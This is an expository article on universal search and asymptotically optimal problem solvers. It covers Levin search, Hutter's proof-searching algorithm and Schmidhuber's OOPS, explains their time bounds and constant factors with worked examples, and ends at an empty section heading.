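# Universal Search and Asymptotically Optimal Problem Solvers as Routes to Self-Improvement

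## Programs, running time and what "optimal" means here

Universal search is a method of solving problems without knowing in advance how to solve them. A computer runs every possible program side by side, gives each a fixed share of its time, and stops when one produces an answer that passes a test. For a wide class of problems, this procedure is provably slower than the best possible program by at most a constant factor, which does not grow with the size of the problem. That factor is usually far too large for direct use, and much of the later research has focused on reducing it.

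Work on this subject builds on three designs. Leonid Levin, a mathematician then working in Moscow, published the first in 1973. His method, Levin search, runs all programs at once and needs a quick way to check whether an answer is correct. Between 2000 and 2002, Marcus Hutter, at the Swiss institute IDSIA, developed an algorithm that doesn't need such a check because it searches for mathematical proofs that a program is correct and fast. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (2002) is the journal version of that work. Between 2002 and 2004, Jürgen Schmidhuber, also at IDSIA, developed the Optimal Ordered Problem Solver (OOPS), a form of Levin search that solves a sequence of tasks and reuses its solutions to earlier ones.

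Self-improvement comes in because search procedures are programs too. A computer that tries all programs also tries all better ways of searching.

### Programs as strings of bits

Engineers had to rewire the first computers, or build new ones, to make them compute something else. According to Levin's *Fundamentals of Computing* (2020), John von Neumann suggested using Alan Turing's idea of a single machine that takes the description of any other machine as part of its input and imitates that machine. Such a machine is a universal computer, and the description is a program. Imitating a machine is only modestly slower than running it. If the original machine takes T steps and its description has length c, the universal machine in Levin's course notes takes about c² times T steps. This slowdown factor depends on the program but not on the input.

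A program p, written in a fixed code, is a string of bits, and its length l(p) is the number of bits. Each bit can be 0 or 1, so there are 2^n strings of n bits. There are 1,024 strings of ten bits and about 10^30 strings of a hundred bits, which is the length of about twelve typed characters.

Most of these strings are useless as programs. Some print an irrelevant message and some run forever, and Turing proved that no general procedure can tell which programs will stop. A searcher therefore has to run the programs side by side, because if it ran each one to completion in turn, the first one that never stopped would block all the rest.

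### Dividing time among infinitely many programs

Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, takes two algorithms for the same problem, A and B, and gives each half of the computer's time. The faster one then finishes in twice the time it would have needed alone. If A needs ten seconds and B ten hours, running both gives an answer in twenty seconds, and nobody has to know beforehand which is faster. With a hundred programs and equal shares, the answer would take a hundred times as long as the fastest program needs alone. Infinitely many programs can't have equal shares, so some must get more than others, and the shares must add up to no more than the computer's total time.

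Halving the share of time for each additional bit of length, so that program p receives 2^-l(p) of the time, fails if the rule applies to all strings, because the shares have an infinite sum. There are 2^n strings of n bits, each with a share of 2^-n, so the strings of any one length would use up all the time.

The remedy is a prefix-free code, in which no program is the beginning of another. The strings 0, 10, 110 and 111 form such a code, and their shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 add up to exactly 1. If 0 is a program, then 00, 01 and every other string that starts with 0 cannot be programs, and this exclusion keeps the total down. By the Kraft inequality, the sum of 2^-l(p) over all programs in any prefix-free code, even an infinite one, is at most 1.

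Suppose we toss a fair coin repeatedly, writing 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and stop as soon as the result is a complete program. The chance of producing a particular program p is 2^-l(p), because all l(p) tosses must match its bits. The same tosses can't produce two different programs, because no program is the beginning of another. The chances of mutually exclusive events add up to at most 1, so the shares, which equal these chances, also add up to at most 1.

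A machine can enforce the condition by itself. In Hutter's 2007 guide, the universal computer reads its input tape from left to right without backing up, and whatever it has read by the time it halts counts as the program. Programmers can also make ordinary strings meet the condition by adding a prefix that gives the string's length, so that the machine can determine where the program ends. For a string of 1,000 bits, they write the number 1,000 in binary, which takes ten bits, then repeat each bit and add 01 as an end mark. The resulting 22-bit prefix lengthens the program by about two per cent but reduces its share of time by a factor of 2^22, or about four million.

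The share 2^-l(p) is also the probability that the searcher assigns, before the search, to p being the program that solves the problem. This probability is called the searcher's prior P(p), or bias, and it is higher for shorter programs. A program that needs t steps by itself and receives the share P(p) finishes after the computer has performed about t/P(p) steps in total. For a 20-bit program that needs 1,000 steps, the total is about a billion steps, which takes one second on a machine that performs a billion steps per second. A 50-bit program with the same running time would take 36 years on that machine.

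Program length is the simplest basis for a prior, but any assignment of probabilities that adds up to at most 1 can be used to divide the time among programs. *The New AI* (Schmidhuber, 2003) mentions one that follows the grammar of a programming language. A prior that gives solutions a higher probability shortens the search, and most practical progress since 1973 has come from finding better priors.

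The choice of universal computer matters in the same way. A program written for one machine can run on a searcher's different machine if it is prefixed with an interpreter, a program that translates from the first machine to the second. If the interpreter is 100 bits long, every such program becomes 100 bits longer, and its share of the search time falls by a factor of 2^100, about 10^30. Theorists can call the choice of machine unimportant because this factor is the same for every problem, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants an answer.

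### Running time and what O-notation discards

Running time depends on the input, so computer scientists express it as a function of the input's size n, usually its length in bits. They compare these functions using O-notation. A running time f(n) is O(g(n)) if the ratio f(n)/g(n) stays below some fixed number for all n. So 3n², 5,000n² and n² + 10^15 are all O(n²). The notation keeps the rate of growth but discards constant factors, such as the 5,000, and additive constants, such as the 10^15.

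Three imaginary programs for the same task show how much the constants ignored in an asymptotic comparison can matter. The first takes n² steps, the second 1,000,000 × n steps and the third n + 10^15 steps. At a billion steps per second, their running times are as follows.

| Instance size n | n² steps | 1,000,000 × n steps | n + 10^15 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 seconds | 1 second | 12 days |
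| 1 million | 17 minutes | 17 minutes | 12 days |
| 1 billion | 32 years | 12 days | 12 days |
| 1 trillion | 32 million years | 32 years | 12 days |

The second and third programs are both O(n), so both are asymptotically faster than the first. But on an instance of size 1,000, the first program is the fastest, and the third is a billion times slower than the first.

"Optimal" in this literature mostly means asymptotically optimal. An asymptotically optimal algorithm is at most a constant slower than the best program for the problem, where the constant does not depend on the size of the instance. The constant may depend on which program is best. In Levin search it is 1/P(p), so it is large when the best program is long. An asymptotically optimal algorithm can therefore be slower than an ordinary textbook method on every input that anyone will ever supply. Hutter's 2002 paper includes the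 warning that 10^42 = O(1), and Schmidhuber wrote that Levin's and Hutter's algorithms may be viewed as "academic exercises" which demonstrate that O-notation can be irrelevant in practice.

Growth rates still matter, most of all the difference between polynomial and exponential time. A polynomial running time is bounded by a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. An example of an exponential running time is 2^n, which doubles with every additional bit. Levin rules out exponential methods on physical grounds. He estimates that the visible universe contains fewer than 2^306 atoms, so a search through all strings of 306 bits would have more candidates than there are atoms.

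### Finding an answer and checking one

Levin search depends on a checker, a procedure that tests whether a proposed answer solves the problem, and it is useful only if checking is much faster than finding. Factoring is the standard example. To find the prime factors of 8,051, one can try dividing by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on until reaching 83, the 23rd prime and the first that divides it evenly. Checking the answer takes one multiplication, 83 × 97 = 8,051.

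For large numbers, finding the factors takes far longer than checking them, even with much better methods than trial division. RSA-250 is a 250-digit product of two large primes, from a series of public challenges. Factoring it took roughly 2,700 core-years (years of work by a single processor core), spread over tens of thousands of machines, according to Schneier's *RSA-250 Factored* (2020). Eric Lu factored the 260-digit RSA-260 in September 2026, as Cook reports in *New RSA number factored*. Anyone can check either result with a single multiplication.

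Nobody has proved that factoring is hard. Levin calls the belief that it is an "unproven faith" on which the security of many encryption schemes depends. Recent news has cast some doubt on that belief. US security agencies announced on 2 December 2026 that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption systems in use, according to Matishak and Martin (2026) in *Feds*. As of the next day, no AI company had publicly announced a method that breaks RSA, which relies on factoring being hard, according to Tangermann (2026) in *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*.

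The general question behind the example is whether P = NP. The class P (unrelated to the prior P(p)) contains the problems that some program can solve in polynomial time. NP contains the problems for which some program can check a proposed answer in polynomial time. Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A computer can check a proposed group in a moment by looking up 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying all groups of 300. Tens of thousands of other problems are equivalent to this one, so a fast method for any of them would yield a fast method for all. If P = NP, such a method exists, at least if "fast" means polynomial time, and a computer can quickly find any answer that it can quickly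 check.

Most computer scientists expect that P ≠ NP, as Basu and Sabin note in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (2026), but the question was still open in early December 2026. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI both published proofs of an algebraic counterpart, VP ≠ VNP, which the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Two days later, Aaronson's *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) included the prediction that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far". Fortnow, however, does not expect to live to see one. Fortnow also points out that the formal answer may not match what is feasible in practice, since P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, or differ from NP while existing software handles the instances people care about.

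### Searching for better searchers

In the 2002 paper, Hutter made exact the claim that a search through all programs includes all better searches, for two procedures from a textbook by Ming Li and Paul Vitányi. The first, SIMPLE, numbers all programs and gives program k a 2^-k share of the time. The second, SEARCH, allocates time according to program length, which gives programs far down the list a larger share. SIMPLE gives program 1,000 a share of only 2^-1000, although about ten bits may be enough to write that program down. Li and Vitányi suggested that SIMPLE was therefore worse even asymptotically, when the growth of the slowdown with k is considered.

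Hutter replied that SEARCH is itself a program, so it has a number n in SIMPLE's list, and SIMPLE runs it along with all the others. Whenever SEARCH would find an answer, SIMPLE finds one too, taking longer by at most a constant factor of 2^n. If n were 100, the factor would be about 10^30. Because the factor can be this large, Hutter still recommends SEARCH in practice.

The argument applies to every search procedure that a computer can run, including those that learn from experience and those that nobody has invented yet. Schmidhuber built OOPS on the same observation, and saw no fundamental difference between a program that solves a problem and one that rewrites the search for solutions. But SIMPLE does not change when SEARCH succeeds. On the next problem, SIMPLE starts again from the top of the list and gives SEARCH the same tiny share of the time as before.

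## Levin search: running every program at once

Designers of planning software often have to choose between depth-first search, which follows one sequence of moves to its end before trying another, and breadth-first search, which extends all sequences by one move at a time. Breadth-first search is often better, but it can fill the computer's fast memory and spill onto the disk, which may slow it down by a factor of 10,000 or more. As Schmidhuber notes in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, a designer who doesn't know which will do better can give half the time to each, which takes at most twice as long as running the better one alone. Levin search extends this from two methods to all programs, and gives each program p a share P(p) = 2^-l(p) of the time.

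### The algorithm and its bound

The search runs in phases, each with a limit T on the number of steps. In each phase, the computer runs every program p for up to P(p) × T steps, including the steps needed to check its output. If no output passes the check, the computer doubles T and starts the next phase. Each phase is finite even though there are infinitely many programs, because the computer skips any program longer than log₂ T bits, which would get less than one step. When T = 1,024, for example, it runs only programs of up to ten bits.

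Suppose the code has four programs, 0, 10, 110 and 111, and only 110 solves the problem, in three steps including the check. The search spends its steps as follows.

| Limit T | Program 0 | Program 10 | Program 110 | Program 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 32 | 16 | 8 | 3 (solved) | not run |

The total is 55 steps. Program 110 has a share of 1/8, so t(p)/P(p), its running time divided by its share, is 24.

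To bound the total in general, let t(p) be the time program p needs to produce its answer, plus the time to check it. The shares add up to at most 1, so a phase with limit T takes at most T steps. Program p succeeds once its allowance P(p) × T reaches t(p), which happens in the first phase whose limit is at least t(p)/P(p). If that phase's limit T equals t(p)/P(p), all phases together take at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + T steps, which is less than 2T, or 2 × t(p)/P(p).

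*A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (Chedid, 2017) presents this proof and credits it to Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of the mathematical theory of induction. The proof leaves out one case. If a limit falls just short of t(p)/P(p), the next limit is almost twice as large as necessary, and the total can come close to 4 × t(p)/P(p). Saving the state of every unfinished program and resuming it in the next phase restores the factor of 2, because all the work up to the end of a phase with limit T then adds up to at most T, which is less than 2 × t(p)/P(p). This requires memory for all the saved states. With ideal time-sharing, in which all programs advance together, the bound is t(p)/P(p) itself, which is the form Hutter states. For a 20-bit program, 1/P(p) is about a million, so a factor of 1, 2 or 4 makes little difference.

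The bound holds for every program that solves the problem, so the one with the smallest t(p)/P(p) determines the search time. Since P(p) does not change with the size of the instance, the search time grows no faster than the running time of the best program. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) considers the same bound for agents built on language models, on tasks whose solutions a program can verify.

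Counting the checking time in t(p) also keeps bad candidates from taking time from other programs. A program may immediately print a wrong answer that takes an hour to check, but that hour comes out of the program's own share.

### Why divide time by probability?

In *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from the mid-1980s that went online in 2013, Solomonoff explains the order of the search by analogy with a gambling house. All bets have the same prize but differ in price and chance of winning, and nobody can place the same bet twice. To spend as little as possible on average before winning, a gambler should start with the bet that has the highest chance of winning per dollar.

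Suppose one bet costs $1 and wins 10% of the time, and another costs $10 and wins half the time. The $1 bet offers a 10% chance of winning per dollar, and the $10 bet offers 5%. A gambler who places the second bet only if the first loses spends $10 on average by starting with the $1 bet (1 + 0.9 × 10) and $10.50 by starting with the $10 bet (10 + 0.5 × 1). In a search, each candidate program p is like a bet, with its running time t(p) in place of the dollar amount and its probability P(p) in place of the chance of winning. The searcher doesn't know the running times in advance, but searching in phases with a doubling limit still tests the candidates approximately in order of t(p)/P(p).

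Solomonoff concluded that the search is within a factor of 2 of the fastest possible method, provided that the prior contains everything the searcher knows about the problem and that only trials can reveal the running times. He warned that this does not solve most of AI, because someone still has to express all the useful knowledge as probabilities, which he did not consider routine.

With the prior P(p) = 2^-l(p), ordering programs by t(p)/P(p) is the same as ordering them by l(p) + log₂ t(p). One more bit of length therefore counts as much as a doubling of the running time. A 20-bit program that takes 2^20 steps ties with a 30-bit program that takes 2^10 steps, because both sums are 40. The smallest such sum over all programs that produce a given answer is the answer's Levin complexity, Kt.

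Levin's *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem* describes a search that generates and checks all answers with a Kt of up to k in time 2^k. The search orders answers by Kt rather than by length, since a short proof may be much harder to find than a long one. Kt also lets us ask how hard a single instance is, such as finding a short proof of Fermat's theorem, whereas complexity theory usually deals only with whole families of instances.

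### A short slow program against a long fast one

Suppose exactly two programs solve a problem. One is 20 bits long and takes 2^n steps on an instance of size n, and the other is 40 bits long and takes n² steps. Both figures include checking. With ideal time-sharing, the 20-bit program finishes after 2^20 × 2^n steps of the whole search, and the 40-bit program after 2^40 × n² steps. At a billion steps per second, these are the waiting times:

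| Instance size n | 20-bit program, 2^n steps | 40-bit program, n² steps | Search ends after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 second | 31 hours | 1 second |
| 20 | 18 minutes | 5 days | 18 minutes |
| 29 | 6.5 days | 10.7 days | 6.5 days |
| 30 | 13 days | 11.5 days | 11.5 days |
| 40 | 37 years | 20 days | 20 days |
| 100 | 4 × 10^19 years | 127 days | 127 days |

Because the 40-bit program is 20 bits longer, the search gives it a share of running time 2^20 times smaller. It still finishes first once 2^n exceeds 2^20 × n², and from then on it determines the search time. This first happens at n = 30, where 2^10 = 1,024 exceeds 30² = 900. The switch happens without anyone specifying that a better program exists or when to use it.

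At n = 30, the search takes about 10^15 steps, or about 11 days. Running the 40-bit program alone would take 900 steps, or less than a millionth of a second. Restarting the programs in every phase could lengthen the search to as many as 46 days.

### SIMPLE, SEARCH and other schedules

SIMPLE, a procedure by Li and Vitányi, numbers all programs and gives program k a 2^-k share of the steps. It runs the programs one step at a time in the order 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4, ..., without phases or a measure of program length. Program 1 gets every second step, program 2 gets every second remaining step, and so on. Program 3 therefore runs every eighth step, starting at step 4. According to Hutter, SIMPLE finishes a program k that needs t steps within 2^k × t + 2^(k-1) steps.

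SIMPLE's schedule is Levin search with an extremely wasteful code, in which program k consists of k − 1 ones followed by a zero. After 10^15 steps, SIMPLE has started only 50 programs. The other procedure, SEARCH, runs every program p of fewer than i bits for 2^i × 2^-l(p) steps in phase i, where l(p) is the length of p in bits. By phase 50, when 2^i is about 10^15, SEARCH may have tried trillions of programs.

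Li and Vitányi's bound for SEARCH replaces the factor 2^k with 2^(K(k)+O(1)). K(k) is the Kolmogorov complexity of k, the length of the shortest program that prints k, and it is at most about 2 log₂ k. For k = 1,000, the exponent is therefore at most about 20 plus a constant, instead of 1,000.

Hutter observed that SIMPLE is slower than SEARCH by at most a constant factor, because it runs SEARCH as one of its own programs. If SEARCH is program 100 in the list and solves a problem in 2^20 × t steps using program 1,000, SIMPLE needs at most about 2^120 × t steps. Without SEARCH in the list, it would need about 2^1000 × t steps.

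A searcher can also drop the requirement that the shares add up to at most 1. In *Frontier Search*, Yi, Glasmachers and colleagues study a method that scores each program's next step, using almost any scoring rule, and always executes the one with the lowest score. If step t of program i has score i × t, a program that needs t steps finishes after the search has taken at most about i × t × log₂(i × t) steps. For program 1,000 and a million steps, that limit is about 3 × 10^10 steps, or 30 seconds at a billion steps per second.

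The improvement over 2^1000 is smaller than it looks. In a list ordered by length, a 40-bit program may be near position 2^40, so the factor i is again exponential in the program's length. Because of the extra logarithm, the search's running time is also no longer within a constant factor of the best program's. The method is attractive in practice because users can choose the cost rule. Yi and colleagues suggest favouring fast programs when someone will run the result many times, and short ones when the aim is to compress data.

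### Bias-optimality

The same proof works for any prior, including one that depends on the problem, and Schmidhuber based a definition on this result. A searcher is bias-optimal if it spends no more time on any candidate than the candidate's probability times the total search time. For any total search time T_max, it therefore solves every problem that has a solution p with t(p) ≤ P(p) × T_max. A searcher is n-bias-optimal if it may need n times as long, which changes the condition to t(p) ≤ P(p) × T_max/n.

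If a solution has prior probability 1/1,000 and takes five seconds to run and check, a bias-optimal searcher finds an answer within 5,000 seconds, and a 4-bias-optimal searcher within 20,000. By the bounds above, Levin search is 4-bias-optimal if it restarts its programs in every phase and 2-bias-optimal if it resumes them, ignoring the overhead of switching between programs. Schmidhuber calls it near-bias-optimal because about half of the search time goes to the last phase.

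The definition measures how well a searcher uses its prior, so a searcher with a bad prior can satisfy it as easily as one with a good prior. Someone who tries all 10,000 codes of a four-digit lock, considers them equally likely and spends one second on each is bias-optimal, with a worst case of 10,000 seconds. If the owner probably used a birth year, a searcher whose prior is concentrated on a hundred such years could open the lock in less than two minutes. Both searchers are bias-optimal and differ only in what they knew beforehand.

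### Two pages without a proof

Levin's theorem on optimal search appears near the end of *Universal Sequential Search Problems* (Levin, 1973), a two-page paper that became famous for its first result. That result identified six problems to which every search problem whose solutions can be checked quickly reduces. It was the independent Soviet discovery of what is now called NP-completeness. The journal received the paper in June 1972.

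An English translation of Levin's paper appears in the appendix to Trakhtenbrot's *A Survey of Russian Approaches to Perebor (Brute-Force Search) Algorithms* (1984). According to Levin's theorem, every search problem has an algorithm whose running time is optimal up to a constant factor and an added term "comparable" with the length of the input. Levin calls two quantities comparable if each is at most a fixed power of the other, so the added time is polynomial in the input length.

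Levin gave neither a proof nor the algorithm. Lipton (2011), in *Levin's Great Discoveries*, counts several key definitions and six important examples in the paper, but "not a single proof". Trakhtenbrot, who worked in Novosibirsk at the time, recalled that the theorem attracted little attention because the discovery of the universal problems overshadowed it. When Levin lectured in Novosibirsk in April 1972, the audience recognised the importance of his results on those problems. But his optimal algorithm never became known there, and in 1980 Vladimir Sazonov published his own optimal algorithm.

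Levin explained how the idea arose in his 2021 talk on Fermat's theorem and human problem solving. Andrei Kolmogorov, who was his supervisor, and Solomonoff had independently used a universal computer to define the information content of a string, in a way that depends only slightly on which computer is used. Levin noticed that a similar construction gives an optimal algorithm for a tiling problem, which is to fill a grid with numbers when the border and the permitted neighbours are given. The algorithm applies to all search problems because they all reduce to tiling.

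Kolmogorov found optimality too abstract and was more interested in the reductions. Levin did not want to publish the reductions until he had connected them to problems that mathematicians cared about, and he spent years trying. Then he got into trouble with the Soviet authorities, and friends urged him to publish everything while he still could. He did, and Kolmogorov let him include the optimal search.

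Solomonoff recalled that before he met Levin, he used the same quantity, running time divided by probability, as a rough estimate of search time, but had no proof that a search could achieve it (quoted in Grace Solomonoff, *A Few Notes on Multiple Theories and Conceptual Jump Size*). He named it "conceptual jump size" and wanted to use it to design training problems, each within reach of a machine that had solved the earlier ones.

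His working notes of January 1979, *LevinSearch79*, contain both the doubling of the time limit and the argument that the probabilities sum to less than 1. He expected useful solutions to have priors above 2^-10, in which case the search would take only about a thousand times as long as running the solution.

The proof missing from Levin's paper is now short enough to serve as an exercise. In *The Levin Translation* (2024), Fortnow describes asking the AI model Claude to translate the Russian original and then fill in the proofs. To prove the theorem on optimal search, Claude built an algorithm that simulates all others in parallel.

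### The optimal inverter and P = NP

Computer scientists often state Levin's result in terms of inverting functions. If F multiplies two primes, then inverting F at 8,051 means finding 83 and 97. Any search problem with a checker fits this form. Let F take a problem and a proposed solution, run the checker, and return the problem if the solution passes. Inverting F at a problem then means finding a solution to it.

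In *On Optimal Inverters*, Chen and Flum prove that every computable function F has an optimal inverter. For every value that F can produce, this inverter takes at most polynomially longer than any other inverter to find an input and verify it. Their construction pairs every algorithm with a test that applies F to the algorithm's output and halts only if the result is the given value, so a wrong answer never stops the search.

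Chen and Flum first run these tested algorithms on a diagonal schedule. Round 1 runs one step of algorithm 1, round 2 runs the next step of algorithm 1 and the first step of algorithm 2, and each later round adds one more algorithm. If algorithm j needs t steps including the test, the schedule finishes it within (t + j − 1)² steps. To get Levin's linear bound, they switch to a doubling schedule that gives each algorithm half as many steps per round as the one before it.

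The doubling schedule has a linear bound but can still take longer than the diagonal schedule. If algorithm 10 needs a billion steps, the diagonal schedule takes up to 10^18 steps and the doubling schedule on the order of 10^12. But if algorithm 100 needs 1,000 steps, the diagonal schedule takes at most 1.2 million and the doubling schedule about 10^33. The bound also depends on the type of machine. Levin stated his theorem for a model of Kolmogorov's with flexible storage. On ordinary Turing machines with several tapes, Chen and Flum's argument gives a quadratic bound.

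An instance of the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete, is a formula built from true-or-false variables using "and", "or" and "not". A solution is an assignment of values that makes the formula true, and checking an assignment is quick. Chen and Flum show, following Yuri Gurevich, that P = NP exactly if the optimal inverter finds solutions for all satisfiable formulas in polynomial time.

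If P = NP, some program decides in polynomial time whether a formula is satisfiable. Running it repeatedly while fixing one variable at a time yields a satisfying assignment. For example, in the formula "(A or B) and not A", setting A to true makes the formula false, so the program returns no. Setting A to false leaves just B, so the program returns yes, and setting B to true completes the assignment. With n variables, this takes about 2n runs, so a program that finds assignments in polynomial time also exists. Levin search runs that program along with all the others. Because the program has a fixed length, the search is slower by only a constant factor and still takes polynomial time.

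If P = NP, Levin search is already a polynomial-time algorithm for all solvable instances of NP problems. A proof of P = NP would establish this even if it gave no hint of a fast method, although the constant factor could make Levin search useless in practice.

The converse requires another step, because Levin search never halts on an unsatisfiable formula. Suppose it finds a satisfying assignment within n^5 steps whenever one exists. A computer can then run it for n^5 steps and answer "unsatisfiable" if it has found nothing. This method requires knowing the polynomial bound as well as the algorithm.

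### Problems without a quick check

Levin search is optimal only on instances that have a solution. An unsatisfiable formula has no satisfying assignment to find, and nobody knows how to prove unsatisfiability with a short certificate for every such formula. Trakhtenbrot pointed out this restriction in 1984 and mentioned Juris Hartmanis's open question of whether an algorithm exists that is optimal for both positive and negative answers.

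The search always halts if an ordinary decision procedure, such as one that tries all 2^n assignments, runs beside it. This slows the search by at most a constant factor on satisfiable formulas. On unsatisfiable formulas, the answer still has to come from the ordinary procedure, which in this example must try all 2^n assignments.

Even for positive answers, Levin search is optimal only among methods that produce a solution. A program that only answers "yes" can be much faster. For example, every whole number greater than 1 has a prime factorisation, so a program can immediately answer "yes" when asked whether one exists, but Levin search has to find the factors. Chen and Flum use formulas that are always satisfiable but whose satisfying assignments are hard to find. They prove that, if some problem outside P has quickly checkable certificates for both yes and no answers, an optimal inverter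 does not give an optimal method for recognising satisfiable formulas.

Many other tasks do have a suitable check. Solomonoff's examples are solving x + sin x = 3, finding proofs, and symbolic integration, where the checker differentiates the proposed answer. He also extends the method to optimisation with a deadline, such as designing the cheapest car that meets given specifications within six months. A program can compute the cost of each candidate design, and the search returns the best one found in time, although no checker can confirm that it is the cheapest possible.

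Hutter lists reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, among the problems that fit neither form. Another is multiplying two n × n matrices. The fastest check of a product he knew of took on the order of n^2.81 steps, the same order as the fast multiplication method he used for comparison. Levin search has to perform at least one check, and usually a great many, so it could not benefit from a multiplication program faster than the check.

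## Hutter's algorithm: searching for proofs of speed

Hutter's algorithm M searches for a mathematical proof that a program is correct on every input. Once it finds one, it can use the program's output without checking it. The proof must also give a limit on the program's running time, so M can spend most of its time on a single fast program.

### What the theorem guarantees

The user gives M a specification p* of the function to be computed. This is typically a slow program that is easy to write, although Hutter also allows a formal description that is not a program. M competes with every program p for which two statements have proofs: p gives the same output as p* on every input, and p takes at most t_p(x) steps on each input x. The bound t_p is itself a small program that calculates a number from x, and time_tp(x) is the time this calculation takes. Theorem 1 states that M's running time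 on x is at most

5 · t_p(x) + d_p · time_tp(x) + c_p

for every such program p and every input x. The constants d_p and c_p depend on p but not on x. Nobody has to know the program, its bound or the proofs in advance.

Suppose some program provably takes at most n² steps on inputs of size n. M then needs at most 5n² steps, plus d_p times the time needed to square n, plus c_p. Squaring is quick even for large n. For example, one million has 20 bits, so the school method squares it in a few hundred bit operations, while n² is a trillion. As n grows, the second term and the constant c_p become negligible compared with 5n². For large enough inputs, M therefore takes at most slightly more than five times the proved bound. Levin search, by contrast, multiplies the running time by 2^l(p) on inputs of every size.

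### The three processes

A formal proof is a sequence of formulas in which each formula is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A computer can check whether a string is a proof, so it can list all proofs by going through all strings in order of length and discarding those that fail the check. Formulas can express programs and their running times, so a single formula can state that p computes the same function as p* and that its running time never exceeds the bound t. If this formula has a proof, the list will eventually contain it.

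M runs three processes side by side. Process A gets 10% of the time and goes through the list of proofs. Whenever the last formula of a proof has the required form for some program p and bound t, A adds the pair (p, t) to a shared list.

Process B, which also gets 10% of the computation time, evaluates the listed bounds on the actual input x. Some bounds take a long time to evaluate, so B runs all the evaluations in parallel and gives each pair a share 2^-(l(p)+l(t)) of its time, as in Levin search. B keeps track of the program with the lowest bound found so far. The best program can depend on the input. If one program provably takes at most n³ steps and another at most 1,000,000 × n², the first has the lower bound at n = 1,000 and the second at n = 10 million.

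Process C has the remaining 80% and runs the program with the lowest bound so far, which is initially p* itself. It runs that program for one step, then starts again with whichever program then has the lowest bound, doubling the number of steps each time. When a program halts, C prints its output and stops all three processes.

Suppose p* would need a million steps on some input. After M has performed 10,000 steps in total, B finds a proof that a newly listed program q needs at most 1,100. (A real proof search would take far longer.) By then C has performed 8,000 steps. It has completed runs of 1, 2, 4, ..., 2,048 steps, 4,095 in total, and is 3,905 steps into a run of 4,096. C spends another 191 steps finishing that run of p*, then starts q, which halts within 1,100 steps. M stops after about 11,600 steps. C has wasted 8,191 steps on p*, less than 1% of the million it would have needed.

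### Where the 5 comes from

Let T_B be the total time M has used when B finishes evaluating the bound t_p(x) of some program p. There are two cases, depending on whether C's next run is long enough for p.

If it is, M finishes within 4 · T_B. When C's current run has length k, its completed runs add up to k − 1 steps. C performs 80% of all steps, so k is at most 0.8 · T_B. The next run has length 2k, which brings C's total to less than 4k steps. M's total is therefore less than 4k / 0.8, which is at most 4 · T_B. This total includes the steps C used on slow programs it tried earlier.

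If the next run is too short, C keeps doubling until a run is longer than t_p(x). The first power of two above t_p(x) is at most 2 · t_p(x), so all the runs through that one total less than 4 · t_p(x) steps. Because C gets only 80% of the time, M needs up to 4/0.8 = 5 times t_p(x). For a bound of 1,100 steps, the last run is 2,048 steps long and the runs total 4,095 steps, which is under 4 × 1,100 = 4,400. Hutter counts the last run in full, although the program halts within its first 1,100 steps.

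The sum 4 · T_B + 5 · t_p(x) covers both cases. What remains is to bound T_B, the time M needs to find the proof and evaluate the bound. There are fewer than 2^(l+1) candidate proofs of up to l bits. Checking one takes on the order of l² steps, because it contains at most about l formulas and the computer has to compare each with the axioms and the earlier formulas. Process A has a tenth of the time, so it needs ten times as long as it would alone. Process B also has a tenth, and gives the pair (p, t_p) only a small part of that. Multiplying both times by 10 and then by the 4 in front of T_B gives Hutter's constants:

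d_p = 40 · 2^(l(p)+l(t_p))

c_p = 40 · 2^(l(proof)+1) · O(l(proof)²)

The analysis assumes that interrupting programs and switching between them takes no time. Hutter notes that a computer can avoid parallel processing by running the processes in turn, in cycles of doubling length. A and B then take at most 4 times as long, and C takes the same time as before.

### The price of finding the proof

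A proof of 1,000 bits would fit into 125 typed characters. With the constant hidden in the O-notation taken as 1, it gives

c_p = 40 × 2^1001 × 1,000² ≈ 9 × 10^308 steps.

At a billion steps per second, this would take about 3 × 10^292 years. Finding a 100-bit proof would still take about 10^36 steps, or 3 × 10^19 years, and 100 bits are hardly enough to state what the proof has to show. Each additional bit roughly doubles the time.

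The other constant, d_p, is usually smaller because the last formula of the proof contains both the program and its bound, which makes the proof longer than the two combined. For a 200-bit program with a 50-bit bound, d_p is about 7 × 10^76.

Process A would find nothing in time on any input a real computer could handle, so M would run p* in longer and longer attempts and take up to about four times as long as p* alone.

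M has to spend the time c_p only once if it solves many instances of the same problem, because the proofs don't depend on the input and process A can save its position and continue from there on the next input. To make the constant itself smaller, Hutter suggests replacing the enumeration of all proofs with a better theorem prover, perhaps for a restricted class of problems, or using "holographic" proofs, a format that under certain conditions allows exponentially faster checking. Hutter hoped that holographic proofs would reduce the constants to their logarithms. But faster checking reduces only the factor l(proof)², which is a million in the example above. It does not reduce the number of candidate proofs, which is the main source of the other factor of about 10^303.

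Chedid presented a simpler variant in 2017 that combines the three processes into one loop. Its stated running time is t_p(x) multiplied by a factor of the order l(proof)², or about a million for a 1,000-bit proof, but this omits an additive constant. The derivation assumes that the search stops by the time its limit reaches t_p(x). However, at limit t the search writes only the first t × 2^-l(proof) characters of a proof, so a 1,000-bit proof is incomplete until t reaches 1,000 × 2^1000. The assumption therefore fails on every input that the fast program could solve in fewer steps than that.

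### Multiplying matrices

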